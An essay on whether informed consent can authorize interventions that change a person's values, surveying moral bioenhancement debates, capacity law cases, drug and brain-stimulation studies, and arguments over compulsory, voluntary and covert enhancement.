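# Consent to moral bioenhancement and other interventions that change one's values

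## Values, consent and the problem of agreeing to change one's values

A value-changing intervention is any drug, implant, training or conversation that alters what a person cares about. Sometimes the change is a side effect. Some bioethicists propose to cause such changes deliberately through moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change to make people's motives or conduct morally better. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's informed consent before any substantial treatment. But someone who agrees to a change of values judges the proposal by one set of values and then lives with the result under another. Philosophers and bioethicists disagree about whether consent can authorize such a change in the way it authorizes ordinary treatment.

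### Values and desires

A person's values are what she cares about across many situations and uses to judge her options. They are more general and stable than a preference between two particular options. A woman who takes the train to work this morning instead of driving has a preference. If she takes it because she thinks people ought to pollute less, and for the same reason eats little meat and seldom flies, her preference reflects a value. Moods pass more quickly than values. After a bad night she may snap at the ticket inspector, and by lunchtime the irritation has gone without her having changed her mind about anything. She also sits in the same carriage every day, but only out of habit, and would move without regret if she learned that another one stops nearer the exit.

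People can mistake a mood for a value, because a mood can change what someone chooses. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, describe a fictional patient, Ruth, whose deep brain stimulator, an implant that passes a current into her brain, treats her Parkinson's disease but also lowers her mood. She is less willing to face a demanding cancer operation that might prolong her life when the device is on, and feels more confident about managing it when the device is off. She understands her options in both states. Nothing in the story suggests that she has stopped caring about a longer life, only that the risks look worse to her when she is low. A surgeon who met her once could easily take her reluctance for a settled view about how she wants to live.

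People also have desires about their own desires. Holton's *Free Will XII*, lecture notes on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, defines a second-order desire as a desire for a desire, and a first-order desire as a desire for anything else. A student who wants to watch another episode of a series has a first-order desire. If she wishes that she wanted to concentrate on her work, an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, she has a second-order one. In a 1971 passage reproduced in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt wrote that only humans seem able to form second-order desires.

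Second-order desires explain why anyone would ask for a value-changing intervention. A man who wishes he were less envious already disapproves of one of his own desires, and a drug that removed the envy would give him something he wants. But a second-order desire need not be a value. The student's wish, for example, may last only until the exam. An intervention strong enough to change people's first-order desires may also change their second-order desires.

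### What informed consent requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that "informed consent" is shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by a person with decision-making capacity. A substantial intervention on a capable adult without such consent is normally wrong, even if her doctors recommend it and it would help her. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that capacity and free agreement are not enough, because the person must also understand what she is authorising.

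In 2015, the UK Supreme Court ruled on how much a doctor must tell a patient in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a case that a mother brought over her son's injuries at birth. Under the court's test, quoted in the case note *Change in Doctors' Information Obligations*, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. In the summary of the judgment held by The National Archives (2015), Lady Hale reasons that a patient may take her own values into account, and that a doctor's general view that caesareans are not in mothers' interests is itself a value judgement. What a doctor has to disclose therefore depends partly on what the patient cares about at the time of their conversation.

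Consent is voluntary if nobody has forced it. Most philosophers think coercion involves a threat to leave the person much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be, if she refuses. Ethics committees also worry about offers so tempting that they distort judgement, such as a large sum for a kidney. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have studied this idea think such distortion happens less often than the committees fear.

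Finally, the person can change her mind. Participants in medical research have a right to leave a study at any point. In treatment too, a capable patient's refusal counts even if she has agreed to the same procedure several times before.

### How a capacity test works

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person is presumed to have capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities, after taking all practicable steps to help the person decide. An unwise decision is not, by itself, proof of incapacity.

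An assessor first considers whether the person can make the decision in question. Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, she cannot if she is unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching a decision, or communicate her decision. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of failing to decide. If she cannot make the decision, the assessor then considers whether an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the cause. She lacks capacity only if it is, and only for this decision at this time. A patient may, for example, have the capacity to agree to a blood test but not to choose between two operations.

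The ability to use or weigh information is the hardest of the four abilities to assess, and MacDonald (2015) decided a case that depended entirely on it, *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*. C, a woman of about fifty, had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and was refusing dialysis, without which she would almost certainly die. One of her consultants put the chance that her kidneys would recover with dialysis at 85 to 95%, though he accepted that the chance was falling as the weeks passed. The hospital asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity. It conceded that she could understand and retain what her doctors told her and could communicate a decision, but two psychiatrists thought that she could not weigh her good prognosis because she had closed her mind to any future in which she got better.

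MacDonald disagreed with the psychiatrists. The medical notes showed that C had received a much more mixed prognosis than they supposed, and she had told several people that she knew she might recover and did not want to. MacDonald distinguished being unable to weigh a fact from deciding, based on one's own values, to give it no weight. C's daughter had said that her mother always based her choices on looks, money and a life that "sparkled", and for such a woman the prospect of illness, ageing and poverty could outweigh survival. MacDonald called the case finely balanced and accepted that others might think the decision unwise, or even immoral. He found that she had capacity and dismissed the hospital's application.

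He later revised his summary of the principles in a 2023 case to take account of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*. The four abilities in section 3 are still the law.

An assessor who follows this approach does not judge whether the patient's values are good or bad, and need not establish that the patient has always held them. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan treats the fit between a choice and a person's commitments as a separate concern, authenticity, one of two that people conflate when they appeal to autonomy. C's lifelong consistency does seem to have helped her in court, because it made her refusal look more like her own judgement and less like a symptom. Someone whose values had changed the month before could not point to such a history.

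### The compassion pill

Suppose a pill makes people more compassionate and less ambitious. It is safe, has no side effects, and doesn't affect memory or reasoning. Anyone who stops taking it regains her old values within a month. A 34-year-old lawyer is considering taking it. She has worked for ten years towards a partnership in her firm and wants it badly, but she also thinks she has become cold and would like to be kinder. Her doctor explains what the pill does, including its likely effect on her career, which is plainly a material risk for a patient like her. Nobody is pressuring her. She meets every condition for informed consent discussed so far.

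To decide, she has to weigh the kindness she would gain against the ambition she would lose, using only her present values. By those values, the partnership matters a great deal. If she takes the pill, it will matter much less to her, so she will live with the consequences under different values from the ones she used to decide. A patient considering a hip replacement does not have this problem. She wants to walk without pain before the operation, and afterwards she can judge the result by the same wish.

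Her second-order desires do not obviously settle the matter, because they conflict. She wants to care more about other people's good, which is a reason to take the pill, but she is also proud of her drive and wants to keep it, which is a reason not to.

Suppose the lawyer takes the pill. A year later she has given up the partnership, spends two evenings a week at a free legal clinic, and says she is glad. Her gladness does not prove that she chose well, because the pill could be expected to produce it either way. Imagine a pill with the opposite effect, which made people more ambitious and less compassionate. Its users might be just as content, and relieved to be less soft-hearted. If the users of both pills approve of the results, we cannot tell from their approval alone which pill improves a life. Their approval is still some evidence, because the pill has not changed everything the lawyer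 cares about. If she were lonely or slept badly, she would presumably notice and still dislike it.

The power to withdraw has the same problem. It protects people in an ordinary drug trial because a participant who gets sick from the drug still dislikes being sick, so she has a reason to leave. The lawyer can also stop whenever she likes, but to have a reason to stop she would need to miss her ambition, and the pill has weakened the values that would make her miss it. Her doctor could ask every month whether she wished to continue, and hear "yes" each time, without learning what she would have thought of the outcome before she took the pill.

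Capacity law does not solve this problem. The changed lawyer can understand, retain and weigh information and communicate a decision as well as she could before the pill, so she still has capacity. On MacDonald's reasoning, this would be true even if she no longer gave her career a thought, because she is able to weigh it and has chosen to give it no weight. A capable patient's present decision prevails, so the lawyer as the pill has changed her has the authority to decide whether to stop taking it.

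Parenthood changes what people care about, and a legal career very often does too, but neither requires a consent form. A compassion pill differs because one person gives it to another and needs permission to do so. The case for a demanding kind of permission is fairly strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that tend to make robust consent necessary, including an intervention's risk, its impact on a life, and how value-laden and controversial it is. The compassion pill carries little medical risk, but it would greatly affect a person's life and is highly value-laden and controversial.

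### Valid, rational and good

People who argue about such cases often don't distinguish between valid consent, a rational choice and a good change. Valid consent permits the doctor to go ahead. A rational choice makes sense given what the chooser believes and cares about. A good change leaves the person, or those around her, better off or morally better.

Consent can be valid even when the choice is irrational. Suppose the lawyer cares about the partnership above everything else, understands that she will probably lose it if she takes the pill, and takes the pill anyway because a coin came up heads. Her doctor may try to talk her out of it, but her consent is valid. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* confirm that a person with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". The change may even turn out to be good for her, leaving her kinder,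 calmer and adored by her trainees, although the choice was irrational given what she valued when she made it.

Now suppose her firm decides its clients want gentler lawyers and threatens to dismiss her unless she takes the pill. She has a mortgage and no prospect of another job, so it is rational for her to give in, but the threat makes her consent invalid. Or suppose her doctor tells her the pill is a vitamin. She takes it for sensible reasons and it only benefits her, but she never agreed to a change in her values.

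A choice can also be valid and rational even though the change it produces is bad. One of her colleagues, who cares most about winning, takes the opposite pill, fully informed and under no pressure. The pill serves everything he cares about. It also makes him harder on his children and crueller to witnesses, and most people would say he has become a worse man.

Not everyone accepts such a clean separation. Some patients refuse a beneficial operation because of a simple factual mistake that there is no time to correct. Julian Savulescu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argued in 1994 about somewhat similar cases that forced treatment can be legitimate because it overrides a "mere desire" and not a rational one. On that view, irrationality can weaken the authority of a refusal. Current medical practice, however, is to respect the refusal. Valid consent is even less closely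 linked to a good outcome. According to the same encyclopedia entry, no theory of well-being, whether based on satisfied desires, pleasure or a list of objective goods, implies that autonomous choice always makes a patient's life better.

The doctor can check whether the lawyer's consent to the compassion pill is valid on the day she agrees, by assessing her capacity, understanding and freedom from pressure. Whether her choice is rational is harder to judge, because that depends on what she cares about, and the pill changes what she cares about. If she then gives up the partnership for the clinic, taking the pill may have been a poor choice by the values she had when she agreed and an excellent one by the values she has now.

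## What moral bioenhancement is and what present drugs and brain stimulation do

No doctor could predict the effects of a real drug as exactly as the lawyer's doctor could predict those of the compassion pill, and the philosophers who began the debate about moral bioenhancement knew this. The debate dates from 2008, when the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published two papers in a special issue. In one, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that people urgently need to become morally better, by biological means if necessary, because otherwise some of them may destroy humanity. In the other, Thomas Douglas made the more modest argument that it is sometimes permissible for a person to take a drug to improve his own motives.

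### The argument from catastrophic harm

For most of their history, humans lived in small groups with simple tools and could help or hurt only the people around them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) hold that human moral psychology still suits that life, but modern technology lets a few people kill millions. A large population is bound to contain some who want to, and cognitive enhancement (using drugs or other biological means to improve memory, attention or reasoning) would speed up the science that enables them to do it. Moral education works too slowly to keep pace. But altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes could in principle strengthen them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that researchers should urgently look for ways to do this.

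Their case relies on the claim that harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent. In 2008 they cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which a gunman killed 32 people within minutes, and wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. The philosopher John Harris called this "manifestly absurd" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He pointed to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board and probably saved them all. Harris adds that vaccines also save lives quickly and, once they have wiped out a disease, go on saving lives every year.

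Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save the passengers only because someone was about to kill them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Staying alive also depends on many conditions, so a killer needs to remove only one, while a rescuer who restores one has not secured the rest. This seems right, and it explains why one malicious person with a modern weapon is so frightening.

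Moral enhancement might not remove the danger. Harris, citing the astronomer Martin Rees, points out that someone could also cause a disaster through incompetence alone. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is enough. But their argument has trouble even with malice, because if a single malevolent person can kill millions, a treatment that makes almost everyone kinder leaves the threat in place. The people most likely to carry out such an attack are also presumably the least likely to volunteer for treatment. This helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wanted safe and effective moral enhancement to be compulsory, which would mean treating people without their consent.

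Critics objected to the claim about cognitive enhancement for a different reason. Cleverer scientists may build deadlier weapons, but they may also develop vaccines sooner and learn to deflect asteroids, and Harris thinks that people would die needlessly if cognitive enhancement had to wait for moral enhancement. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that faster science could also make moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that the proposal threatens what it is meant to promote.

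Persson and Savulescu say that their critics have misread them. They had called scientific progress worse "in one respect", not overall, and they want research to go faster, with some of it directed at moral enhancement. Harris had already called that caveat disingenuous, because the 2008 paper also said that eliminating the risk would require morally enhancing everyone. Either way, their later position is much more modest. It supports funding research into moral enhancement but gives no reason to hold back cognitive enhancement in the meantime.

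### Is moral education too slow?

Persson and Savulescu think that people have improved very little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how much technology has advanced. Harris replies that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism in the last hundred years alone. He also thinks that racism usually involves false beliefs, which evidence and argument can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that argument helps, but they suspect that tolerance often hides a xenophobia that returns when resources run short. They cite Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. In a later exchange with the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, they add that official ideals such as human rights have advanced further than people's motives and behaviour.

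Persson and Savulescu quote Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, at the death rates of a typical tribal society. This counts against their case for moral bioenhancement, because the rates fell without drugs. They respond that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth, so even a large improvement may not be enough.

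The case for moral bioenhancement is stronger when the problem is weakness of will. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Someone who knows she ought to give more to charity but doesn't may not be helped by knowing it more clearly. That leaves room for something that works on motivation, though something non-biological, such as a standing order at the bank, would also work.

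### Are the great harms individual failings?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that solving the world's worst problems requires better motives. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, he calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that a few well-chosen drugs could solve war, terrorism and climate change. He attributes these mostly to economic and political inequalities within and between nations, and thinks that removing the incentives for selfish and short-sighted behaviour would achieve more than any medical programme. Particular societies have been free of many of these threats for long periods, or have managed them, without altering human biology.

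In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu reply that institutions need people willing to adopt them. Agreements that would deal with climate change and global poverty have been under consideration at the United Nations for decades. Persson and Savulescu argue that countries haven't adopted them because people in affluent countries, and in those becoming affluent, don't care enough about others to accept the sacrifice.

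A treaty can fail for reasons other than low motivation. A voter may care deeply about flood victims abroad and still oppose a carbon tax because she expects other countries to go on polluting whatever hers does. More altruism would not change that expectation. BioEdge's *Is moral bioenhancement even possible?* summarises a paper in which the ethicists Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Arleen Salles doubt that moral bioenhancement would even increase support for good reforms. These problems don't show that motives are irrelevant to reform, but they make it much harder to claim that a drug for altruism would avert catastrophe.

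### Does a biological basis make morality treatable?

Persson and Savulescu support their claim about biology with evidence that identical twins resemble each other in altruism and the sense of justice. They also cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's view that women are on average more empathetic than men. They suggest making other men more like those who already resemble women in empathy and aggression.

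Harris objects that the traits that lead to wickedness are also traits that morality needs. A woman who felt no strong aversion to the man who had tortured her brother would be missing something, and he doubts that any drug could weaken only the aversions people ought not to have. Persson and Savulescu grant that some anger is useful, but think it should be proportionate to the offence and that a sense of justice would keep it so. They describe a well-balanced person but do not explain how a drug would produce one. The drug would have to raise or lower several dispositions by the right amounts, which would differ from person to person because people start with different dispositions.

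They do not claim that such a drug exists. Harris quotes the 2008 paper as saying that treatment of the core moral dispositions was possible in practice "only to a very small extent". Three years later they wrote that the techniques were not imminent and that developing them would take "quite possibly too much time". Harris also objects that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong, an objection that applies even if the techniques work perfectly.

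### What would count as a moral enhancement

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) says that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. He defines a motive as a mental or neural state that will cause a person to act if no other motive opposes it.

The phrase "taken in sum" means that a treatment can be an enhancement even if it makes someone worse in some respects. For example, a drug might make someone slightly less loyal to her friends but much less cruel to strangers. Because the definition depends on what can reasonably be expected, people can classify a treatment before they take it, which matters if they are to consent to it. A treatment that was reasonably expected to work therefore counts as an enhancement even if it fails. Douglas does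 not require a drug, so anything else with a reasonable expectation of success also counts, including a course of self-criticism.

People disagree about which motives are good, and more sympathy would improve a callous man but might overwhelm someone who already feels too much. Douglas therefore looks for changes that nearly everyone could accept. He proposes reducing what he calls counter-moral emotions, which are bad motives in themselves or get in the way of good ones. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. A judge with such an aversion may weigh two people's claims unfairly without noticing, and may find it hard to sympathise with one of them. On Douglas's account, reducing the aversion would help her whether good judgement depends on reasoning or on feeling. He claims only that reducing such emotions would improve some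 people in some circumstances.

Douglas argues that motives produced by a pill can be better than the motive for taking it. He gives the example of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by his fellow marchers, and comes home with much less hatred of Jews. The man's motives have improved, although he went for a racist reason.

Other definitions are based on outcomes and count an intervention as a moral enhancement if it leads people to behave better or do less harm, whatever their thoughts or motives. Definitions based on virtue require the intervention to make someone a better moral agent, who responds to the right reasons in the right circumstances. Sparrow writes that a drug meeting that standard would have to make people "brave only in the service of a just cause". In *The duty to be morally enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) define moral enhancement by the two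 drives they want to strengthen, altruism and the sense of justice.

Suppose a man drinks at the same pub every Friday and hits people who annoy him. One drug would make him so drowsy by nine o'clock that he goes home to bed without hitting anyone. Judged by its outcome, the drug is a moral enhancement. Douglas would not count it, because the man's motives are no better and he would still hit someone if he managed to stay awake. Another drug weakens the impulse itself, and Douglas would probably count this one. Yet the man is now also less likely to step in if a stranger attacks a teenager outside the pub, and Douglas says of such a case that impulsive aggression may be exactly what the situation requires. Someone who defines moral enhancement by virtue could say that the man is less likely to hurt his fellow drinkers but no better at judging when to be angry.

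Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, describes an attempt by Earp and colleagues to address that last worry. They would enhance people's ability to tell when empathy is appropriate, and to feel or suppress it accordingly, rather than simply increase empathy. This goal is attractive, but far harder for a drug to achieve than dampening an emotion. *Moral enhancement*, an encyclopaedia entry by Forsberg and Douglas, defines the term broadly enough to cover both doing the right thing more often and acting from the right motives.

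Another problem with strengthening someone's motivation to be moral is that he may be wrong about morality. Kudlek reports the objection that terrorists can be altruistic, even empathetic, in their devotion to a cause. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, complains that Persson and Savulescu's original paper did not highlight the difference between ensuring that people improve and making them more motivated to be moral. A person asked to consent would want to know which of the two he was being offered.

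### What drugs have done in experiments

Persson and Savulescu write in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* that altruism and the sense of justice have biological bases that drugs such as oxytocin can affect. Sparrow writes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that advocates are extrapolating from a few studies of oxytocin, propranolol and serotonin.

In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain, and compared its effects with those of a placebo and another drug. After citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to judge it forbidden to kill one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a game where rejection costs both players money. The researchers attributed both results to a stronger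 aversion to harming others. Anyone who thinks that one ought to save the greater number would say that citalopram made the volunteers' moral judgement worse.

In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues tested propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure and other heart conditions, on 36 white volunteers. Each took a single 40-milligram dose or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which. The volunteers then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair faces of different races with pleasant and unpleasant words. The usual bias disappeared in the propranolol group, but explicit prejudice, measured by a questionnaire, did not change. This is close to what Douglas had in mind when he wrote about racial aversion. But the study tested one dose on a small sample and measured reaction times, which is far from showing that a prejudiced employer would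 hire more fairly.

Oxytocin, a hormone that researchers usually give as a nasal spray, is the most awkward case for advocates of moral bioenhancement. Kudlek lists trust, sympathy and generosity among the attitudes it promotes. But in a series of placebo-controlled experiments, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that it led men to favour their own group and, to a lesser extent, to think worse of outsiders. Persson and Savulescu regard this partiality as one of humanity's chief moral defects. A famous 2005 experiment reported that oxytocin made people trust strangers with more of their money, but when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with a much larger sample, they found no overall effect. They saw a possible effect in less trusting people under one condition, but said it needed confirming.

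More recently, bioethicists have turned to other candidates, including psychedelics. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* is a plan for a review of the ethical arguments.

### What brain stimulation has done

Researchers can also alter brain activity from outside the skull, by passing a weak electric current between electrodes on the scalp or by applying magnetic pulses. In *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017) searched for such work up to January 2016 and found 48 articles on morally relevant behaviour. For some studies they give the effect size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, for which 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

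Some brain stimulation results look impressive. Stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex reduced racial bias on an implicit association test (*d* = 0.99), and stimulating part of the right prefrontal cortex reduced aggression in volunteers who had been socially excluded (*d* = 0.62). In another study, stimulation on the right reduced unprovoked aggression (*d* = 1.5), but only in men. A second experiment by the same lead researcher, with the electrodes placed elsewhere, found no effect on aggression.

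Two studies of lying conflict more directly. Both teams stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain, in both hemispheres. Volunteers became quicker to lie about general knowledge in one study (*d* = 1.5) and slower to lie in the other (*d* = 2.57). The teams used different currents and durations, which perhaps explains the conflict, but someone considering stimulation would want to know beforehand which result to expect. A third team found that stimulation made volunteers lie better and feel less guilty about it.

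The effect of brain stimulation on generosity can depend on the situation. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject it, and then neither gets anything. When researchers applied one kind of current to the right prefrontal cortex, players gave about a third more in the ultimatum game but less in the dictator game. Darby and Pascual-Leone suggest that the current may have made people more inclined to follow social norms, not more altruistic. Another team used magnetic pulses on the same region and reduced giving in both games.

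The most consistent finding in their survey concerns punishment. In three studies, two using magnetic pulses and one using an electric current, researchers tried to dampen activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and volunteers became less willing to punish unfair offers at their own expense. Acceptance of these offers rose by 35.4% in one of the magnetic studies and by 21.2% in the study with a current, although volunteers in the latter thought the offers just as unfair as before. In a fourth experiment, on mock criminal cases, magnetic pulses led people to recommend lighter punishments without changing how much they blamed the offender. The agreement across methods is encouraging, but it is hard to say whether these people had become more forgiving or just less willing to stand up to a cheat.

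Even this pattern is uncertain. Several of the effects appear only in men or only in women, and such results can easily arise by chance. Darby and Pascual-Leone warn that their survey probably under-reports failures, because journals favour positive results, and that nobody knows how a given stimulation protocol affects brain physiology. They conclude that stimulation can change moral behaviour but is unlikely to improve it in every situation, and may sometimes make it worse.

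### What a doctor could truthfully say

If the lawyer asked her doctor for the closest thing to a compassion pill, he could tell her that some drugs and forms of electrical brain stimulation have changed how volunteers answered moral dilemmas, divided money or scored on a test of bias. But he could not tell her that any of them would make her more compassionate. The experiments mostly measured behaviour in a single task, during or after a session, and people who give more in one game and less in another have not obviously changed their values. An experiment with a single dose also cannot show what a year of treatment would do to her.

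He would have little to tell her about the dangers, either. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 publications and found that authors had paid "remarkably little attention" to safety and side effects, including possible changes to a person's identity. They also thought many authors overestimated what was feasible. Doctors know a good deal about the physical side effects of both drugs in the 2010 and 2012 experiments, because the drugs have established medical uses, but they couldn't infer from this what the drugs would do to the lawyer's character.

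A lack of evidence need not prevent valid consent. People can consent to experimental treatments whose effects nobody can predict, provided they are told this. The lawyer could consent to a drug with unknown moral effects on the same terms. But if her doctor told her only that it was a moral enhancement, she would be agreeing to an improvement he had no grounds to promise. If the drug were oxytocin, he would have to tell her that it might not increase her trust in strangers and might make her favour her own group. She hopes to become kinder, so she would surely want to know this before taking it.

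## Voluntary, compulsory and covert moral enhancement

The lawyer would ask for a compassion pill because she already regrets being cold to people. A man planning to release a deadly virus has no such regret and would not ask for one. The people who most need moral enhancement are therefore the least likely to volunteer for it. This selection problem hardly matters if the aim is to help people like the lawyer become kinder, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause.

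Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in Gibson, 2020, *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*). The requirement would apply to everyone, however decent they already were. According to Gibson, Persson and Savulescu defended this position in 2013 but have since moved away from it.

In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson argue that a moral enhancement can leave someone's autonomy intact even if it stops her acting wrongly. They think this is most plausible when she chooses the treatment autonomously and it weakens a desire that was restricting her autonomy, as a violent impulse might. But they add that a treatment that does undermine autonomy could still be justified in some circumstances.

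### Education and fluoride

Like fluoride, a drug for altruism could be added to the water supply without asking each customer. The people who benefit most from fluoride are often those who neglect their teeth. But fluoride does not change what people care about. A woman who opposes fluoridation can drink the water for ten years and still oppose it. If the water contained a drug for altruism, she might drop her objection because of the drug, so the government could not take her silence as a sign that she had been wrong.

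Fluoride also affects everyone's teeth in much the same way. Darby and Pascual-Leone object that the case for obligatory enhancement assumes that one intervention could improve all moral decisions, which their survey of brain stimulation contradicts. An intervention that improved some moral decisions and worsened others would be harder to justify imposing on everyone than fluoridation is.

Education is a closer match to compulsory moral enhancement, because schools try to change children's values without waiting for them to agree. But a teacher who explains why bullying is wrong gives pupils reasons they can dispute. Also, Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement because they think moral education is probably too weak to prevent disaster. The more effective a drug is compared with education, the less people's acceptance of compulsory schooling can justify making the drug compulsory.

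Most countries require only children to attend school, so the comparison supports compulsory treatment of children at most. Persson and Savulescu may not mind this. According to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, they do not rule out imposing enhancement without consent and believe it would work best on children. Children cannot easily refuse, which removes the selection problem for the next generation. But treating only children would leave dangerous adults untreated for decades, and Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on the danger being urgent.

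### Rakić's case for volunteers

The bioethicist Vojin Rakić agrees that preventing catastrophe may require moral bioenhancement, but he wants it to be voluntary. In his reply to Persson and Savulescu, *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he argues that they are biased toward survival at any cost. According to Gibson, Rakić regards freedom as an essential part of human existence. He argues that a state that compelled everyone to take the treatment would destroy that freedom, and so inflict a kind of "ultimate harm", Persson and Savulescu's term for the catastrophe they fear. Rakić would keep education compulsory and encourage people to take moral enhancement. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) present voluntary enhancement as a way to avoid choosing between extinction and survival at any cost.

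Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody's will is free of physics and biology, and that some limits on freedom are welcome, such as being too disgusted to eat faeces. Rakić answered in 2017 that free will is not a matter of degree, and that compulsory enhancement would push people below the threshold for having it.

Putting compulsion in the same class as extinction seems exaggerated. If the state made people kinder, they would still raise children and argue about politics. But compulsion can be wrong without being as bad as extinction, especially if it has only a small chance of preventing a disaster.

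Rakić has more trouble explaining why enough people would volunteer. He suggests that moral people tend to be happier, so people would volunteer out of self-interest. Gibson finds this unconvincing, given how many people were wary of a Covid-19 vaccine. The promise of happiness would also appeal mainly to people who already suspect that being moral benefits them, and people who enjoy hurting others are unlikely to think so.

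### Could partial uptake be enough?

Gibson tries to defend the voluntary approach by arguing that a programme need not reach everyone. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people once enough of their neighbours are immune, because the infection has too few people left to infect. In the simplest model of an epidemic, if each case would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, the disease declines once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. When *R* is 4, this threshold is three-quarters.

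Behaviour can also spread. Gibson cites work by Trevor Foulk and colleagues on rudeness in organisations, which can pass from one employee to a second and then to a third who never met the first. Gibson argues that if enough people took a moral enhancement, bad behaviour would spread less because fewer people would pick it up and pass it on. Good behaviour would spread more, even to people who had refused the treatment, because they would see it everywhere. Gibson doesn't say how many people would be enough, and accepts that the number may be impossible to find or so high that only compulsion could reach it.

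The simple model of herd immunity assumes that people mix at random and that immunity is spread evenly among them. Volunteers for moral enhancement would not be spread evenly. A violent extremist learns mostly from other extremists, and hardly any of them would volunteer either, so nine-tenths of a country could take the drug without the drug changing anyone he listens to.

Gibson concedes that herd immunity would not directly stop individuals or small groups bent on mass killing, and leaves them to the police and counterterrorism agencies. But Persson and Savulescu proposed compulsion because of such people. Gibson's argument is better suited to harms that many people cause together, such as climate change, where each person who behaves better helps a little and may influence a neighbour.

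### Crutchfield's case for secrecy

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield also thinks that the people to worry about would not volunteer. But ordinary compulsion would miss some of them, because someone who can hide a laboratory from the police could presumably avoid a clinic. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, the authorities ought to give it to people without telling them. He assumes that the treatment would be safe and effective and that nothing else could prevent ultimate harm. He does not argue in the article that moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, but in a later book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues that it should be both compulsory and covert.

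Crutchfield compares two programmes. In one, doctors openly give children the treatment at the age when they receive vaccines, and record it. In the other, children get it along with their vaccines, but nobody tells them or their parents, and it never appears in their health records. He treats both as public health measures, like quarantine, and judges them by the values of public health ethics.

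Under the open programme, some parents would claim religious exemptions, or come to believe that the treatment caused unrelated diseases. Others would forget. The state would have to punish refusal with fines, exclusion from parts of public life or even prison. Rich families could afford the fines, and doctors who disapproved could decline to give the treatment. The secret programme would avoid all this. Fewer people would escape it, so it would be more likely to prevent ultimate harm, and nobody would suffer from knowing that the state had altered their character. Crutchfield concludes that secrecy is better for utility, liberty, equality and fairness. He concedes that openness is better for transparency, and perhaps for trust and solidarity, but he gives these less weight.

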